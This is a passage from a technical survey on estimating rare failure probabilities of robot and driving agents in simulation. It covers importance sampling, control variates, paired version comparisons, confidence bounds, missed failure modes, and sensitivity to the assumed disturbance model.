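Recent work in robotics applies this correction with the real robot as the accurate model and a simulator as the cheaper one. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a version called prediction-powered inference. They average the scores from many simulations, then add the average of the real score minus the simulated score in a small set of paired trials. This is a control variate with β set to 1.

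They tested robot arms on pick-and-place tasks with partial credit, using 60 paired trials and hundreds or thousands of extra simulations.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation, real and simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, trained on one task | 0.72 | over 25 per cent |
| π₀, a general robot model, four positions | 0.59 | over 20 per cent |
| π₀, three easier positions | about −0.05 | none |

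More simulation could improve these results only up to a point, because the correction still depends on 60 real trials. To raise the correlation, the team used the same random seed for the policy in simulation and in the real world, and averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly shifted starting positions.

For pass-or-fail outcomes, setting β to 1 reduces the variance only if more than half of the failures in simulation also happen in reality. In the example with rates of 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, it would raise the variance by 40 per cent, even with unlimited simulator runs.

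In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) choose β from the data and can also train a model to predict the real measurement from the simulated ones. In their best result, 138 real samples combined with simulation gave an estimate as precise as 807 real samples alone. They say that rare, extreme outcomes are not their focus. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

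Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) note in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* that importance sampling and bias correction both work best with a simulator close to reality. They propose weighting each real trial according to a "bet" on its result, based on many deliberately varied simulators. This introduces bias when the weights depend on the outcomes, and they prove that the method beats a plain average only if it reduces variance by more than the squared bias.

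None of these methods makes a rare failure more likely to appear in a small number of real trials. If a robot fails once in a thousand attempts, there is a 94 per cent chance that 60 trials will contain no failures. The paired differences then provide almost no evidence about whether the simulator produces the right failures.

### Replaying and reweighting old runs

When developers retrain an agent, the tester can replay the disturbances recorded in earlier tests. A deterministic agent has to run again on each recorded sequence, because its new actions lead to new states and perhaps a different outcome. The original importance weights remain valid if the nominal disturbance probabilities don't depend on the state. If they do, as with drivers who react to the agent, the tester has to recompute those probabilities along the new trajectory. If the new run lasts longer than the recording, the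 tester can draw the remaining disturbances from the nominal model.

The replay has to include the safe runs as well as the failures. Replaying only the failures shows which ones the developers have fixed, but it can't reveal new failures. The developers also must not have trained the new version on the replayed runs. An agent trained on all the recorded failures may survive them all and still fail in slightly different conditions.

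If the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, the tester can reuse old runs without new simulation. At each step of an old run, the tester divides the new version's probability of taking the recorded action by the old version's, then multiplies these ratios to get the run's weight. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this off-policy evaluation. It doesn't work for deterministic agents, because a new version that would have acted differently at any step has zero probability of producing the recorded run.

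Even for random agents, this product becomes unstable over long runs, as other importance weights do. If each action is drawn from a Gaussian and retraining shifts its mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, the average squared weight over 1,000 steps is about 22,000. Luo and colleagues mention doubly robust estimators, which reduce this noise by using an approximate value function as a control variate. Reweighting also gives an estimate of zero for the new version if no old run failed.

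### Comparing two versions on the same disturbances

Developers often want to know whether retraining helped. To find out, the tester can estimate the difference in failure rates directly with a paired test, in which both versions face the same disturbances. Pairs in which both versions fail or both survive contribute nothing to the difference, so they add no noise. The table shows an example with expected counts for 100 million pairs.

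| | New version fails | New version survives |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 600 | 400 |
| Old version survives | 100 | 99,998,900 |

In 100 million runs each, the old version of the agent fails 1,000 times and the new one 700 times. With separate disturbances, the variance of the difference is proportional to the total number of failures, 1,700. With shared disturbances, it is proportional to the number of pairs in which only one version fails. There are 500 of these, 400 where only the old version fails and 100 where only the new one does. Estimating the improvement with a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 56 million pairs of runs with shared disturbances, compared with 189 million runs of each version with separate ones.

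Fewer runs are enough just to show that the versions differ in safety. If there are 20 pairs in which only one version fails, and the old one fails in 16 of them, equally safe versions would produce a split at least this uneven only 1.2 per cent of the time. At these rates, it takes about 4 million pairs to find 20 such pairs.

Pairing helps only when the versions tend to fail on the same disturbances. This is likely if the versions are similar, the runs are short and the danger comes mainly from outside the agent. Once the versions act differently, the same gust of wind may hit them in different situations, and over a long run their failures can become almost unrelated. The simulator can also break the pairing if it draws all its random numbers from one stream, because an extra draw triggered by one version changes every later disturbance in that run. Giving each source of randomness its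 own stream prevents this.

In the gust example, the tester can draw one wind strength per step and use it for both the old agent and a retrained one. The old agent moves up in the strongest 20 per cent of winds, and the retrained agent only in the strongest 18 per cent. This change reduces the failure rate by two thirds, to 9.2 × 10⁻⁷. Because the winds are shared, the retrained agent never gets above the old one while both are running, so it fails only when the old one does. Pairing the runs this way roughly halves the number needed to measure the improvement, from 101 million of each version to 52 million.

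Importance sampling also works with paired runs. If p doesn't depend on the agent's state, both runs in a pair have the same weight, and the tester averages the weighted difference in outcomes. The proposal has to favour disturbances on which the versions disagree. A proposal fitted to the old version's failures may never draw the disturbances behind the 100 failures that only the new version has. The test would then typically show a fall from 1,000 failures to 600, when the true figure is 700.

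In her slides on multifidelity Monte Carlo, Willcox describes a related method for engineering design that uses results from an earlier design as the control variate for the current one. This could also work for agents if the earlier version's failure rate is already well known. But when failures are rare, the two versions' failures must overlap heavily, just as a faster simulator's failures must overlap with those of the full simulator.

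### Starting from the old proposal

A proposal learned for one version of an agent is often a good starting point for the next. In the gust example, if the tester builds a proposal for the retrained agent from the old agent's exact value function, about 11 runs give a relative error of 10 per cent, compared with 108 million plain runs. The old function is wrong for the new agent, but the two agents fail in the same way, so the ratios between the function's values at neighbouring positions are still nearly right.

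Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, measured how well learned adversaries transfer between agents. They used a grid world, in which the adversary tries to catch the agent, and a road crossing, where the car has a blind spot. Each environment had one series of agents that improved over time and another whose agents behaved differently but had similar ability. In the improving driving series, the blind spot shrank from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions.

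They compared three ways of reusing the adversary's action values. The simplest kept the last network and retrained only its final layer. The second mixed all earlier networks with a new one trained from scratch, using state-dependent weights. The third also transformed the states and action values before mixing, so that an adversary trained to attack from one direction could help find failures in an agent vulnerable from another.

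All three gave a better start than an untrained adversary, but retraining the final layer usually ended up performing worse than training from scratch. For the improving agents, mixing old networks cut the number of training steps by up to 50 per cent in the grid world and to less than a tenth in some driving cases. When the grid-world agents behaved differently from one another, plain mixing took longer than training from scratch, while the transformed version saved up to 50 per cent. Like those of Koren and colleagues, these results concern finding failures, not measuring how often they occur.

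To estimate the failure rate, the tester can freeze the transferred adversary and apply importance weights to a new batch of runs, much as Uesato and colleagues did with the failure predictor they trained on weaker agents.

### When retraining creates a new failure

A retrained agent can fail in ways that no earlier version did. In the gust example, suppose retraining introduced a fault that makes the agent overshoot position 0 and crash in one in a million recoveries. The new agent's failure rate is now 1.92 × 10⁻⁶. The old value function is zero at position 0, so runs sampled from the old proposal never reach it. Their results vary little and give a rate of 9.2 × 10⁻⁷, less than half the true one. The developers would conclude that retraining had reduced the failure rate by two thirds, when the true reduction was only one third.

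Mixing in nominal runs makes the estimate unbiased again, but finding this fault takes about a million of them on average. Searching the new agent without inherited data is more likely to find it. The new network in Corso and Kochenderfer's mixture partly does this, although the old networks still influence where it explores. The tester can also compare the two versions' actions on recorded observations from ordinary runs, which needs no simulation, and start searches from the situations where the actions differ most. This would still miss a fault in states that the old agent never reached.

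## Confidence intervals and missed failure modes

The old proposal for the retrained gust agent gave estimates that varied little and were less than half the true rate. Importance sampling often goes wrong this way. When an unbiased estimate depends on a few very rare runs with very large weights, most batches contain none of those runs and underestimate the rate, while an occasional batch greatly overestimates it.

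### Two failure modes and one proposal

Suppose a driving agent skids with probability 6 × 10⁻⁶ per run and loses track of a pedestrian with probability 4 × 10⁻⁶, so μ is 10⁻⁵. Under the proposal, half the runs end in a skid, each with a weight of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and one in a million ends in a tracking failure, with a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁶ = 4. The tester draws 10,000 runs.

| | No tracking failure in the batch | One tracking failure |
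|---|---|---|
| Chance | 99 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Estimate | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.06 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 95 per cent interval | 5.9 to 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 to 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Effective sample size | about 5,000 | about 1 |

The estimates average 10⁻⁵, the true rate. But the nominal 95 per cent interval contains that rate in only 1 per cent of evaluations, the ones whose estimate is forty times too high. A tester who discards the huge weight as an outlier loses the only evidence of the tracking failures. The true relative error is about 400 per cent, and reducing it to 10 per cent would take 16 million runs, compared with 10 million for plain simulation.

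In 99 per cent of cases, neither the sample variance nor the effective sample size reveals the missing failures, because the batch looks just like one from an agent that never loses track of a pedestrian. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) describes the effect as making the failure set look smaller than it is. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that the variance is usually harder to estimate than the quantity itself. Here the tracking failures account for 40 per cent of μ but more than 99.999 per cent of the variance.

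The missed mode can even be the more common one. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a Gaussian variable with a failure limit on each side. If the crosswind agent's limits are 4 on the right and −3.5 on the left, and the proposal is centred at 4, the estimate will almost always cover only the failures on the right. The true rate is about eight times the estimate, but the proposal reaches the left limit only once in about 30 trillion runs.

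Waiting for the sample variance to become small doesn't help. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, with high probability, this criterion will be met by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance. A tester of the driving agent who stops when the estimated relative error reaches 10 per cent will stop after about 100 runs, with a one in 10,000 chance of having seen a tracking failure.

### Checks that can reveal a missed mode

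Repeating the final batch with the same proposal does little to reveal a missed failure mode. Ten batches of 10,000 runs have a 90 per cent chance of containing no tracking failure, in which case their estimates will be similar but wrong because they all omit that mode.

It's better to repeat the whole procedure, including the search for a proposal, from different starting points. Suppose each search has a 30 per cent chance of finding the tracking failures and otherwise finds the skids. Ten searches then have a 97 per cent chance of finding both. Some will give a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ and others 4 × 10⁻⁶. The true rate is the sum of the two, 10⁻⁵, though a tester could mistake them for rough measurements of the same number. Drawing 5,000 new runs from each kind of proposal, with deterministic-mixture weights, would give the full rate with a relative error of about 1 per cent.

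Repeated searches can all miss the same failure mode. On the pendulum that Corso and colleagues tested, ten repetitions of one method gave closely matching results, but all missed one direction in which the pendulum can fall.

Comparing importance sampling with splitting is a stronger check because the two methods usually miss failure modes for different reasons. But both tend to give estimates that are too low, so agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. In 2021, Arief and colleagues tested both methods on a two-dimensional problem with a known answer and rates as low as about 10⁻²⁴. Estimates from the cross-entropy method with a single peak were about 50 per cent too low, even though their estimated relative error was mostly below 5 per cent. Estimates from adaptive splitting were 30 to 40 per cent too low. A tester who didn't know the true rate might have taken the two results as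 rough confirmation of each other. The comparison is also less useful if one method supplied the training data for the other, as in Norden and colleagues' OpenPilot study.

A defensive share of nominal runs is a weak check for missed failure modes. If 1,000 of the 10,000 runs are nominal, the chance that they include a tracking failure is 0.4 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 750,000 nominal runs.

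The weights allow two further checks. Their average over all runs, including the safe ones, should be close to 1 if the proposal can produce everything the nominal model can. This check detects a proposal that misses much of normal operation, but missing the tracking failures would change the average by only 4 × 10⁻⁶. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the largest observed weights and uses the fit to judge reliability. That could help in the gust example with a gust probability of 0.9, where longer paths have steadily larger weights, but not with the driving agent, where all observed weights are the same until a weight of 4 appears.

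Finally, a tester can try the whole procedure on a problem with a known answer, for example by planting a fault in the simulator. The tester could count a run as failed whenever an unusual combination of disturbances with a known probability occurs. The estimate should then rise by that probability. If a colleague chooses the combination, the tester can't steer the search towards it. Passing this test shows that the method finds faults like the planted one, but real faults may be harder to find.

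### Intervals for weighted sums and for splitting

For importance sampling with a frozen proposal, the usual 95 per cent interval is

estimate ± 1.96 · s/√N,

where s is the standard deviation of all N contributions, including the zeros from safe runs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a similar formula, with 2.58 in place of 1.96 for 99 per cent confidence and weights rescaled to add up to 1. Both rely on the estimate being roughly normally distributed, which is a poor assumption if a few runs supply most of the total. If every failure has the same weight, as with the swapped gusts, the tester can avoid the assumption by calculating an exact binomial interval for the share of failing runs and multiplying both ends by the weight.

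In splitting, copied runs share ancestors, so the tester repeats the whole algorithm M times and treats each result as one observation. The interval is the average plus or minus t · s/√M, where s is now the standard deviation of the M results and t comes from Student's t distribution. For ten repetitions, t is 2.26. The same approach works for bridge sampling.

The average must include any repetition that gave an estimate of zero, because leaving it out would bias the result upwards. Averaging the logarithms of the estimates would bias the result downwards, by about 11 per cent if single estimates have a relative error of 50 per cent and their logarithms are normally distributed.

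### A bound that holds for any number of runs

A tester who wants a guarantee has to allow for the largest contribution a run could have made, even if no such run occurred. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, a paper from April 2026, does this with an empirical Bernstein bound. With probability at least 1 − β,

μ ≤ estimate + √(2V · ln(2/β)/N) + 7W · ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

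where V is the sample variance of the contributions and W is the largest possible weight. (This is the form that the paper's proof gives. The theorem as printed puts the last term under the square root, apparently by mistake.)

The bound assumes independent runs from a fixed proposal and computable densities for p and q. The paper uses a defensive mixture, so W is 1 divided by the nominal distribution's share of the mixture. The nominal distribution must lie within the set of starting conditions that the tester wants to certify. This set comes from a simplified model, which predicts that the controller will meet its specification from every start in the set. A more accurate simulator then measures how often that prediction is wrong.

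In one experiment, a car had to brake behind another. The simplified model assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car managed only 3. It crashed in 0.845 per cent of 100 million plain simulation runs. The gap between the weighted bound and this rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for an exact binomial bound from plain simulation. The faster convergence can't continue indefinitely, because the nominal share of the mixture keeps the variance above zero.

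In the other experiment, a quadrotor with 12 state variables had to stay within a range of heights. The true rate was about 1.37 per cent. With a million runs and β = 10⁻⁶, the weighted bound was 1.38 per cent and the binomial bound was 1.43 per cent.

The bound is much less useful for failure rates far below 1 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence, its last term alone is about 8.6W/N. W is at least 1 for a defensive mixture, so certifying a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ with this bound takes at least 860,000 runs. Plain simulation can do it with 300,000 runs if none of them fails.

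A tighter inequality could improve the constant but not remove the problem. If no weight can exceed W, a failure mode with probability m appears in each run with probability at least m/W. After N runs without it, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that m is at most about 3W/N. For the driving agent, with 10,000 runs and one tenth of them drawn from the nominal distribution, W is 10 and the bound is 3 × 10⁻³, or 300 times the true failure rate.

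Knowledge of the agent can make W far smaller. With the swapped gusts, algebra shows that every failure has a weight of 3.81 × 10⁻⁶. The Bernstein bound from 1,000 runs is then typically about 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, only 6 per cent above the true rate.

### A deliberately high estimate

We may instead know that stronger disturbances are always worse, a property Arief and colleagues called "orthogonal monotonicity" in 2021. If a disturbance vector causes a failure, so does any vector at least as large in every component. A single safe run then proves that many others are safe. For example, an agent that survives a wind of 3 and a sensor error of 2 must also survive any combination in which neither is larger.

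Their method uses this property to get an upper bound:

1. Simulate a first batch of runs, preferably including many near the failure boundary.
2. Mark as safe every vector that some safe run proves to be safe.
3. Train a neural network to separate failing from safe vectors, then adjust its threshold until it labels as safe only vectors marked in step 2.
4. Estimate the probability of the network's failure region by importance sampling, with a Gaussian peak at each of the region's locally most likely points.

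The region, called an outer approximation, contains every real failure, so its probability is at least μ. The last step doesn't need the simulator because it only uses the network to check whether a vector is in the region. If the network is poor, the bound is too high but still valid.

In 2022, Arief and colleagues compared this bound with an ordinary importance-sampling estimate that uses the same kind of network but simulates the final runs. They also tried an iterative version of the bound, collecting the first batch in several rounds near the current boundary. The table shows each result divided by the reference rate.

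| Method | Car cutting in ahead of the agent | Traffic-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimate | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Upper bound | 5.33 | 14.26 |
| Iterative upper bound | 2.49 | 9.54 |

The ordinary estimates look almost perfect, but the reference rates are rough. Arief and colleagues say the reference rates came from a million plain runs. At the rates they report, that many runs would produce about 20 crashes and only two misclassified signs.

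If an upper bound on an agent's failure rate is below the safety limit, that is enough to show that the agent meets the limit. Upper bounds are a poor way to rank agents, though, because the bound may be five times the true rate for one agent and twice the true rate for another. Arief and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring the ordinary estimate when comparing vehicles.

The guarantee also depends on the monotonicity assumption, which is plausible for a car following another that brakes harder and harder. It's hard to see why it would hold for image noise, since making every pixel brighter could make a sign easier to read. An agent can also cope with a strong disturbance but fail under a weaker one, for example if only the strong one triggers its emergency braking.

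### When a huge variance does no harm

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that testers sometimes worry too much about missed modes. A mode that contributes almost nothing to μ can still dominate the variance, even though no batch of realistic size will include a sample from it.

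Suppose the crosswind agent's limits are 4 on the right and −6 on the left, and the proposal is again centred at 4. The variance is about six billion times that of plain Monte Carlo, entirely because of failures on the left. But these make up only 0.003 per cent of μ, and the chance of drawing one is below 10⁻²³ per run, so in practice they hardly affect the estimate's accuracy.

Bai and colleagues therefore propose a standard called probabilistic efficiency, under which the estimate must be close to μ with high probability, using a number of runs that grows more slowly than any power of 1/μ. The strong form requires the relative error to shrink towards zero as failures become rarer. Sufficient conditions for this are that the proposal handles the main failures efficiently, that the other failures make up a vanishing share of μ, and that a batch is very unlikely to contain any of them. The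 weak form requires only that the estimate be of the right order of magnitude. For the driving agent, their error formula guarantees that the estimate is within 45 per cent of the true rate with 95 per cent probability, and nearly all of that margin allows for the missed tracking failures.

Their experiments support the argument. In one, they estimated how often a ten-step random walk crosses a threshold, which can happen in ten locally most likely ways. When the sampling distribution had a peak at only the most likely of these, 10,000 runs gave (9.15 ± 0.52) × 10⁻⁸. With a peak at all ten, the result was (9.23 ± 1.12) × 10⁻⁸, so covering every mode roughly doubled the width of the interval. In a test of a digit classifier with 784 noisy pixels, finding the first 100 likely failure points took a week, but using up to 41 of them made no noticeable difference to the estimate.

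In both experiments, the researchers could compute the most likely failure, so they knew that their proposal covered it. Someone testing a black-box agent usually knows only the most likely failure found so far. The 99 per cent of batches for the driving agent would look the same whether the missing mode had a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ or 4 × 10⁻¹². Bai and colleagues say that their standard should complement the variance-based ones, which remain safer when a tester can find all the modes. Bai and colleagues' intervals are valid only if the number of runs is not too large, because a larger batch might include one of the neglected failures.

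### What to report

A reader can't judge from an estimate and its interval alone whether a failure mode is missing, so a report should also contain the following:

| Item | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|
| Total simulator steps, including searches, proposal training and discarded runs | Whether plain simulation would have done as well |
| Number of independent repetitions, and whether each one refitted the proposal | Whether the repetitions could have found different modes |
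| Largest observed weight and largest possible weight | How much depends on one run, and how probable an unseen mode could be |
| Each failure mode found, with its number of runs and its share of the estimate | Whether a known way of failing is absent |
| Stopping rule, and any results left out | Whether the choice of when to stop biased the estimate |

The total should include any substantial computation outside the simulator. In the traffic-sign test, Arief and colleagues spent 72 hours finding the first 100 likely failure points, then stopped, although many more remained. A count of simulator runs would not include those 72 hours or show that the search was unfinished.

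A list of failure modes is more informative if it includes the number of independent searches that found each one. Suppose ten searches each end in one failure mode, and three of those modes are found only once. The Good–Turing formula, which statisticians use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, gives an eleventh search about a 30 per cent chance of finding a new mode. If all ten searches end in the same two modes, another search of the same kind will probably not find a new one, although a different kind of search might.

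The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of runs in advance. A tester who stops at a target effective sample size should say so, because *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* (2021) warns that effective sample size can help judge a proposal but doesn't measure the quality of the estimate. If the tester extends a test because the first result looked wrong, the report should give both results and the reason for continuing.

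## How the estimate depends on the assumed disturbance model

Every method described so far estimates the failure probability under the nominal model p. If p is wrong, more simulation makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error that p introduces. In their bridge-sampling paper, Sinha and colleagues assume that p is known and warn that a gap between p and the real environment could lead to overconfidence in the agent.

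### Why small errors grow

If the true gust probability is 0.22 instead of the assumed 0.20, the failure rate rises by a factor of 2.8, from 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.11 × 10⁻⁶. The straight path to failure needs nine gusts, so making each gust 10 per cent more likely multiplies that path's probability by 1.1⁹, or about 2.4. Longer paths contain more gusts, so their probabilities increase by a larger factor. Rarer failures usually require more disturbances, which makes their rates even more sensitive to this kind of error. With failure at position 100, the same error would multiply the rate by about 150,000.

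A tester who estimates the gust probability from 1,000 recorded steps gets a 95 per cent interval from about 0.175 to 0.225. The failure rate at the upper end is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, fifteen times the rate at the lower end. With the swapped gusts, 34 simulated runs are enough for a relative error of 10 per cent, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the recorded data. Reducing the relative error from the recorded data to 10 per cent would take about 47,000 steps.

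*Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (Huang, Arief and colleagues, 2019) calls these two parts input uncertainty and simulation uncertainty. The variance of the estimate is their sum, but the usual confidence interval includes only simulation uncertainty, so it is likely to be too narrow.

The gust example has only one number to estimate. With continuous disturbances, the shape of the distribution also matters, especially in the tails, where there is little data. Suppose an agent fails when the wind exceeds 4 standard deviations. If the wind is Gaussian, the failure rate is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If it follows a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the rate is 6.0 × 10⁻⁴, or 19 times higher. The two distributions are similar near the mean, and 1,000 winds recorded under the t distribution have a 55 per cent chance of including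 none above 4 standard deviations.

The effect of a poorly known tail on the estimate depends on how failures happen. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) studies the probability that a sum of many independent inputs exceeds a high limit. When the inputs have light tails, like the Gaussian, the sum usually exceeds the limit because many inputs are somewhat high, and a moderate amount of data describes such values well. When the tails are heavy, a single enormous input usually causes the event, so a model that stops at the largest recorded value can miss almost all of the probability.

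The bootstrap, which resamples the data to get an interval, does not solve this problem. For heavy tails, it greatly understated the uncertainty even when the number of data points approached one over the target probability. Fitting a distribution to the largest observations helped somewhat but could introduce its own bias. Estimating how heavy the tail is was more useful, because it could identify cases where the interval was likely to be too narrow.

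### Gusts that come in clusters

Real disturbances often persist. One gusty minute tends to follow another, and a sensor blinded by the sun usually stays blinded for several readings. A model that draws the disturbance at each step independently can match the average strength of real disturbances and still make long runs of harmful ones far too rare.

In the table, gusts occur on 20 per cent of steps in every row. Only the correlation between one step and the next changes.

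| Correlation | Chance of a gust after a gust | Chance of a gust after a calm step | Failure rate | Compared with independent gusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 times |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 148 times |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.5 × 10⁻³ | 2,300 times |

Even a correlation of 0.03 multiplies the failure rate by 2.3. A tester who measured the correlation over 1,000 steps couldn't distinguish 0.03 from zero, because the standard error would be about 0.03.

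When each step has only two possible outcomes, the correlation fully describes how neighbouring steps depend on each other, but wind speeds can depend on each other in ways that correlation doesn't capture. Lam (2016), in *Sensitivity to Serial Dependency of Input Processes*, points out that testers usually assume a particular form of dependence, such as each value being a fraction of the last plus Gaussian noise, and vary only its correlation. If the true dependence has another form, this method can understate the effect of dependence. He adds that even the best fitted model of dependence may have errors that more data doesn't remove.

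### Trying other models without new runs

A tester can find the failure rate under another nominal model from runs that already exist. Write p′ for the new model. The agent and the simulator haven't changed, so each stored run would end the same way, and only its weight is different:

new estimate = (1/N) · Σᵢ (p′(τᵢ)/q(τᵢ)) · 1[τᵢ fails].

This estimate needs the disturbances of the failing runs, their probabilities under q and the total number of runs. It is unbiased if q can produce every failing run that is possible under p′. The table shows the estimate for runs simulated with the swapped gust probability of 0.8.

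| Assumed gust probability | Failure rate | Runs for 10 per cent relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 37 |
| 0.20 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 34 |
| 0.22 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 |
| 0.25 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 70 |
| 0.29 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 520 |
| 0.30 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8,600 |
| 0.31 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | no number is enough |

The same runs work for weakly clustered gusts, with about 50 runs needed at a correlation of 0.1 and about 210 at 0.25, but at 0.5 the variance is infinite. When runs are long and contain many disturbances, the model can change much less before reweighting becomes unreliable. If a tester reweights plain runs with 1,000 Gaussian disturbances to a model whose standard deviation is 5 per cent larger, the average squared weight is already about 200. At 10 per cent it is about 6 billion. The tester should therefore check the effective sample size for each new model and simulate again if it drops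 sharply.

Huang, Arief and colleagues use reweighting to measure input uncertainty. They resample the recorded data hundreds of times, refit the nominal model to each resample, and reweight the same simulated runs to each fitted model, so they need no further simulation. The spread of the resulting estimates shows how much the estimate depends on the data. They note that the weights can become extremely large when the data leave the parameters very uncertain, but regard this as a sign that the fitted model is itself unreliable.

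The derivative of the failure rate with respect to a parameter also comes from existing runs. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, give the formula. For a parameter γ of the nominal model,

d ln μ/dγ = average of d ln p(τ)/dγ over failing runs,

where the failing runs must appear in their nominal proportions, so the tester weights them by p/q. If γ is the gust probability, a run with g gusts and c calm steps contributes g/γ − c/(1 − γ). Failing runs have 11.44 gusts and 2.44 calm steps on average, which gives 11.44/0.2 − 2.44/0.8, or about 54. Raising the gust probability by 0.01 therefore multiplies the failure rate by about e^0.54, or 1.7. The 34 runs that estimate μ to within 10 per cent give this derivative to within about 3 per cent.

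Dupuis and colleagues also derive limits on the derivative that hold for every event of a given rarity, so the tester doesn't have to simulate each kind of failure. For the agent that fails when a Gaussian wind exceeds 4, the derivative with respect to the average wind is 4.23, and their upper limit is 4.55. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard statistical inequality, gives 178, which is too loose to be useful. A tester can use limits like these to identify the parameters that hardly matter and focus on measuring the others.

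### The worst case within a given distance

Reweighting covers only the alternative models the tester thinks of. A robust bound is the highest failure rate over all models within a certain distance of the assumed model p, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose an alternative model has a failure rate of m, higher than the nominal rate μ. The closest such model to p multiplies the probability of every failing run by m/μ and the probability of every safe run by (1 − m)/(1 − μ). Any other way of reaching m only adds to the divergence. The worst case for a divergence budget D is therefore the m that solves

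m · ln(m/μ) + (1 − m) · ln((1 − m)/(1 − μ)) = D.

This equation depends on the agent only through μ. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) reviews the general result, which holds for a family of distances. The table compares the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the chi-squared distance, another member of that family, which is scaled so that the two agree for very small changes to a model.

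| Nominal failure rate | Worst case, Kullback–Leibler budget of 0.01 | Worst case, chi-squared budget of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 8.2 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

A divergence budget of 0.01 allows a failure rate of one in a million to rise about 1,600-fold, even though shifting the mean of a single Gaussian disturbance by just 0.14 standard deviations uses the whole budget. Making the agent a thousand times safer, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, only halves the upper bound on its failure rate, so we can learn almost nothing about the agent from the bound.

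To keep the worst-case failure rate within a factor of e (about 2.7) of the estimate, the divergence budget can be no larger than the estimated failure rate. There is rarely enough data to justify a budget that small. Even if a model has the correct form, fitting k parameters to n observed runs typically leaves it at a divergence of about k/(2n) from the truth. With one parameter and a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, getting the divergence down to the budget takes about 500,000 observed runs.

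The chi-squared distance gives tighter bounds because it penalises large probability ratios more heavily. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) makes a similar comparison using Rényi divergences, which include a rescaled chi-squared distance. The Rényi bounds are tighter than the Kullback–Leibler bounds for sufficiently rare events, and the paper suggests computing both and using the lower. But a tighter bound is valid only if the true model lies within the smaller set, and a heavy-tailed disturbance can be close to p by one measure and infinitely far from it by another.

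### Narrower sets of models

The generic bound is so high because the worst-case model, unlike any real wind, raises the probability of exactly those runs in which this agent fails. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of worst-case methods, describes a similar fictitious adversary in control theory, which can change the noise arbitrarily but incurs a Kullback–Leibler penalty.

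A tester can exclude such models by allowing only certain parameters to vary. In the gust example, raising the gust probability from 0.20 to 0.22 produces a divergence of about 0.0022 per run and a failure rate of 8.1 × 10⁻⁶. The generic bound for the same divergence is 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 64 times as high.

The narrower set can include models in which gusts are not independent. Suppose we know from measurements or physics that the chance of a gust is at most 0.22 at every step, whatever happened before. A higher position is always more dangerous for this agent, so the worst model in the set uses 0.22 at every step. Its failure rate, 8.1 × 10⁻⁶, is therefore a valid upper limit for every model in the set. Clustered gusts with a correlation of 0.1 fall outside the set, because they raise the chance of a gust after a gust to 0.28.

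Lam's approach instead keeps the distribution of each single disturbance fixed and searches for the worst dependence between neighbouring steps, up to a set limit. His measure of dependence equals the squared correlation when each step has two outcomes. In the gust example, a limit of 0.01 therefore allows correlations from −0.1 to 0.1, and the failure rate lies between 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. This range is wide, but it depends on the correlation between neighbouring steps, which the tester can measure.

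Physical limits also bound the disturbances in the model. Tyre grip limits how hard the car ahead can brake, and its mass limits how quickly it can change direction. A model with these limits can't produce a high failure rate from impossible manoeuvres. But if the tester sets a limit too tightly, the model also excludes failures that could really happen.

### Learning and checking a disturbance model

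Researchers usually fit the nominal model to recordings of normal operation, such as recordings of flights for aircraft encounters and of human drivers for traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues, who fitted their highway model this way, say that a failure rate is meaningful only insofar as the nominal distribution can be estimated.

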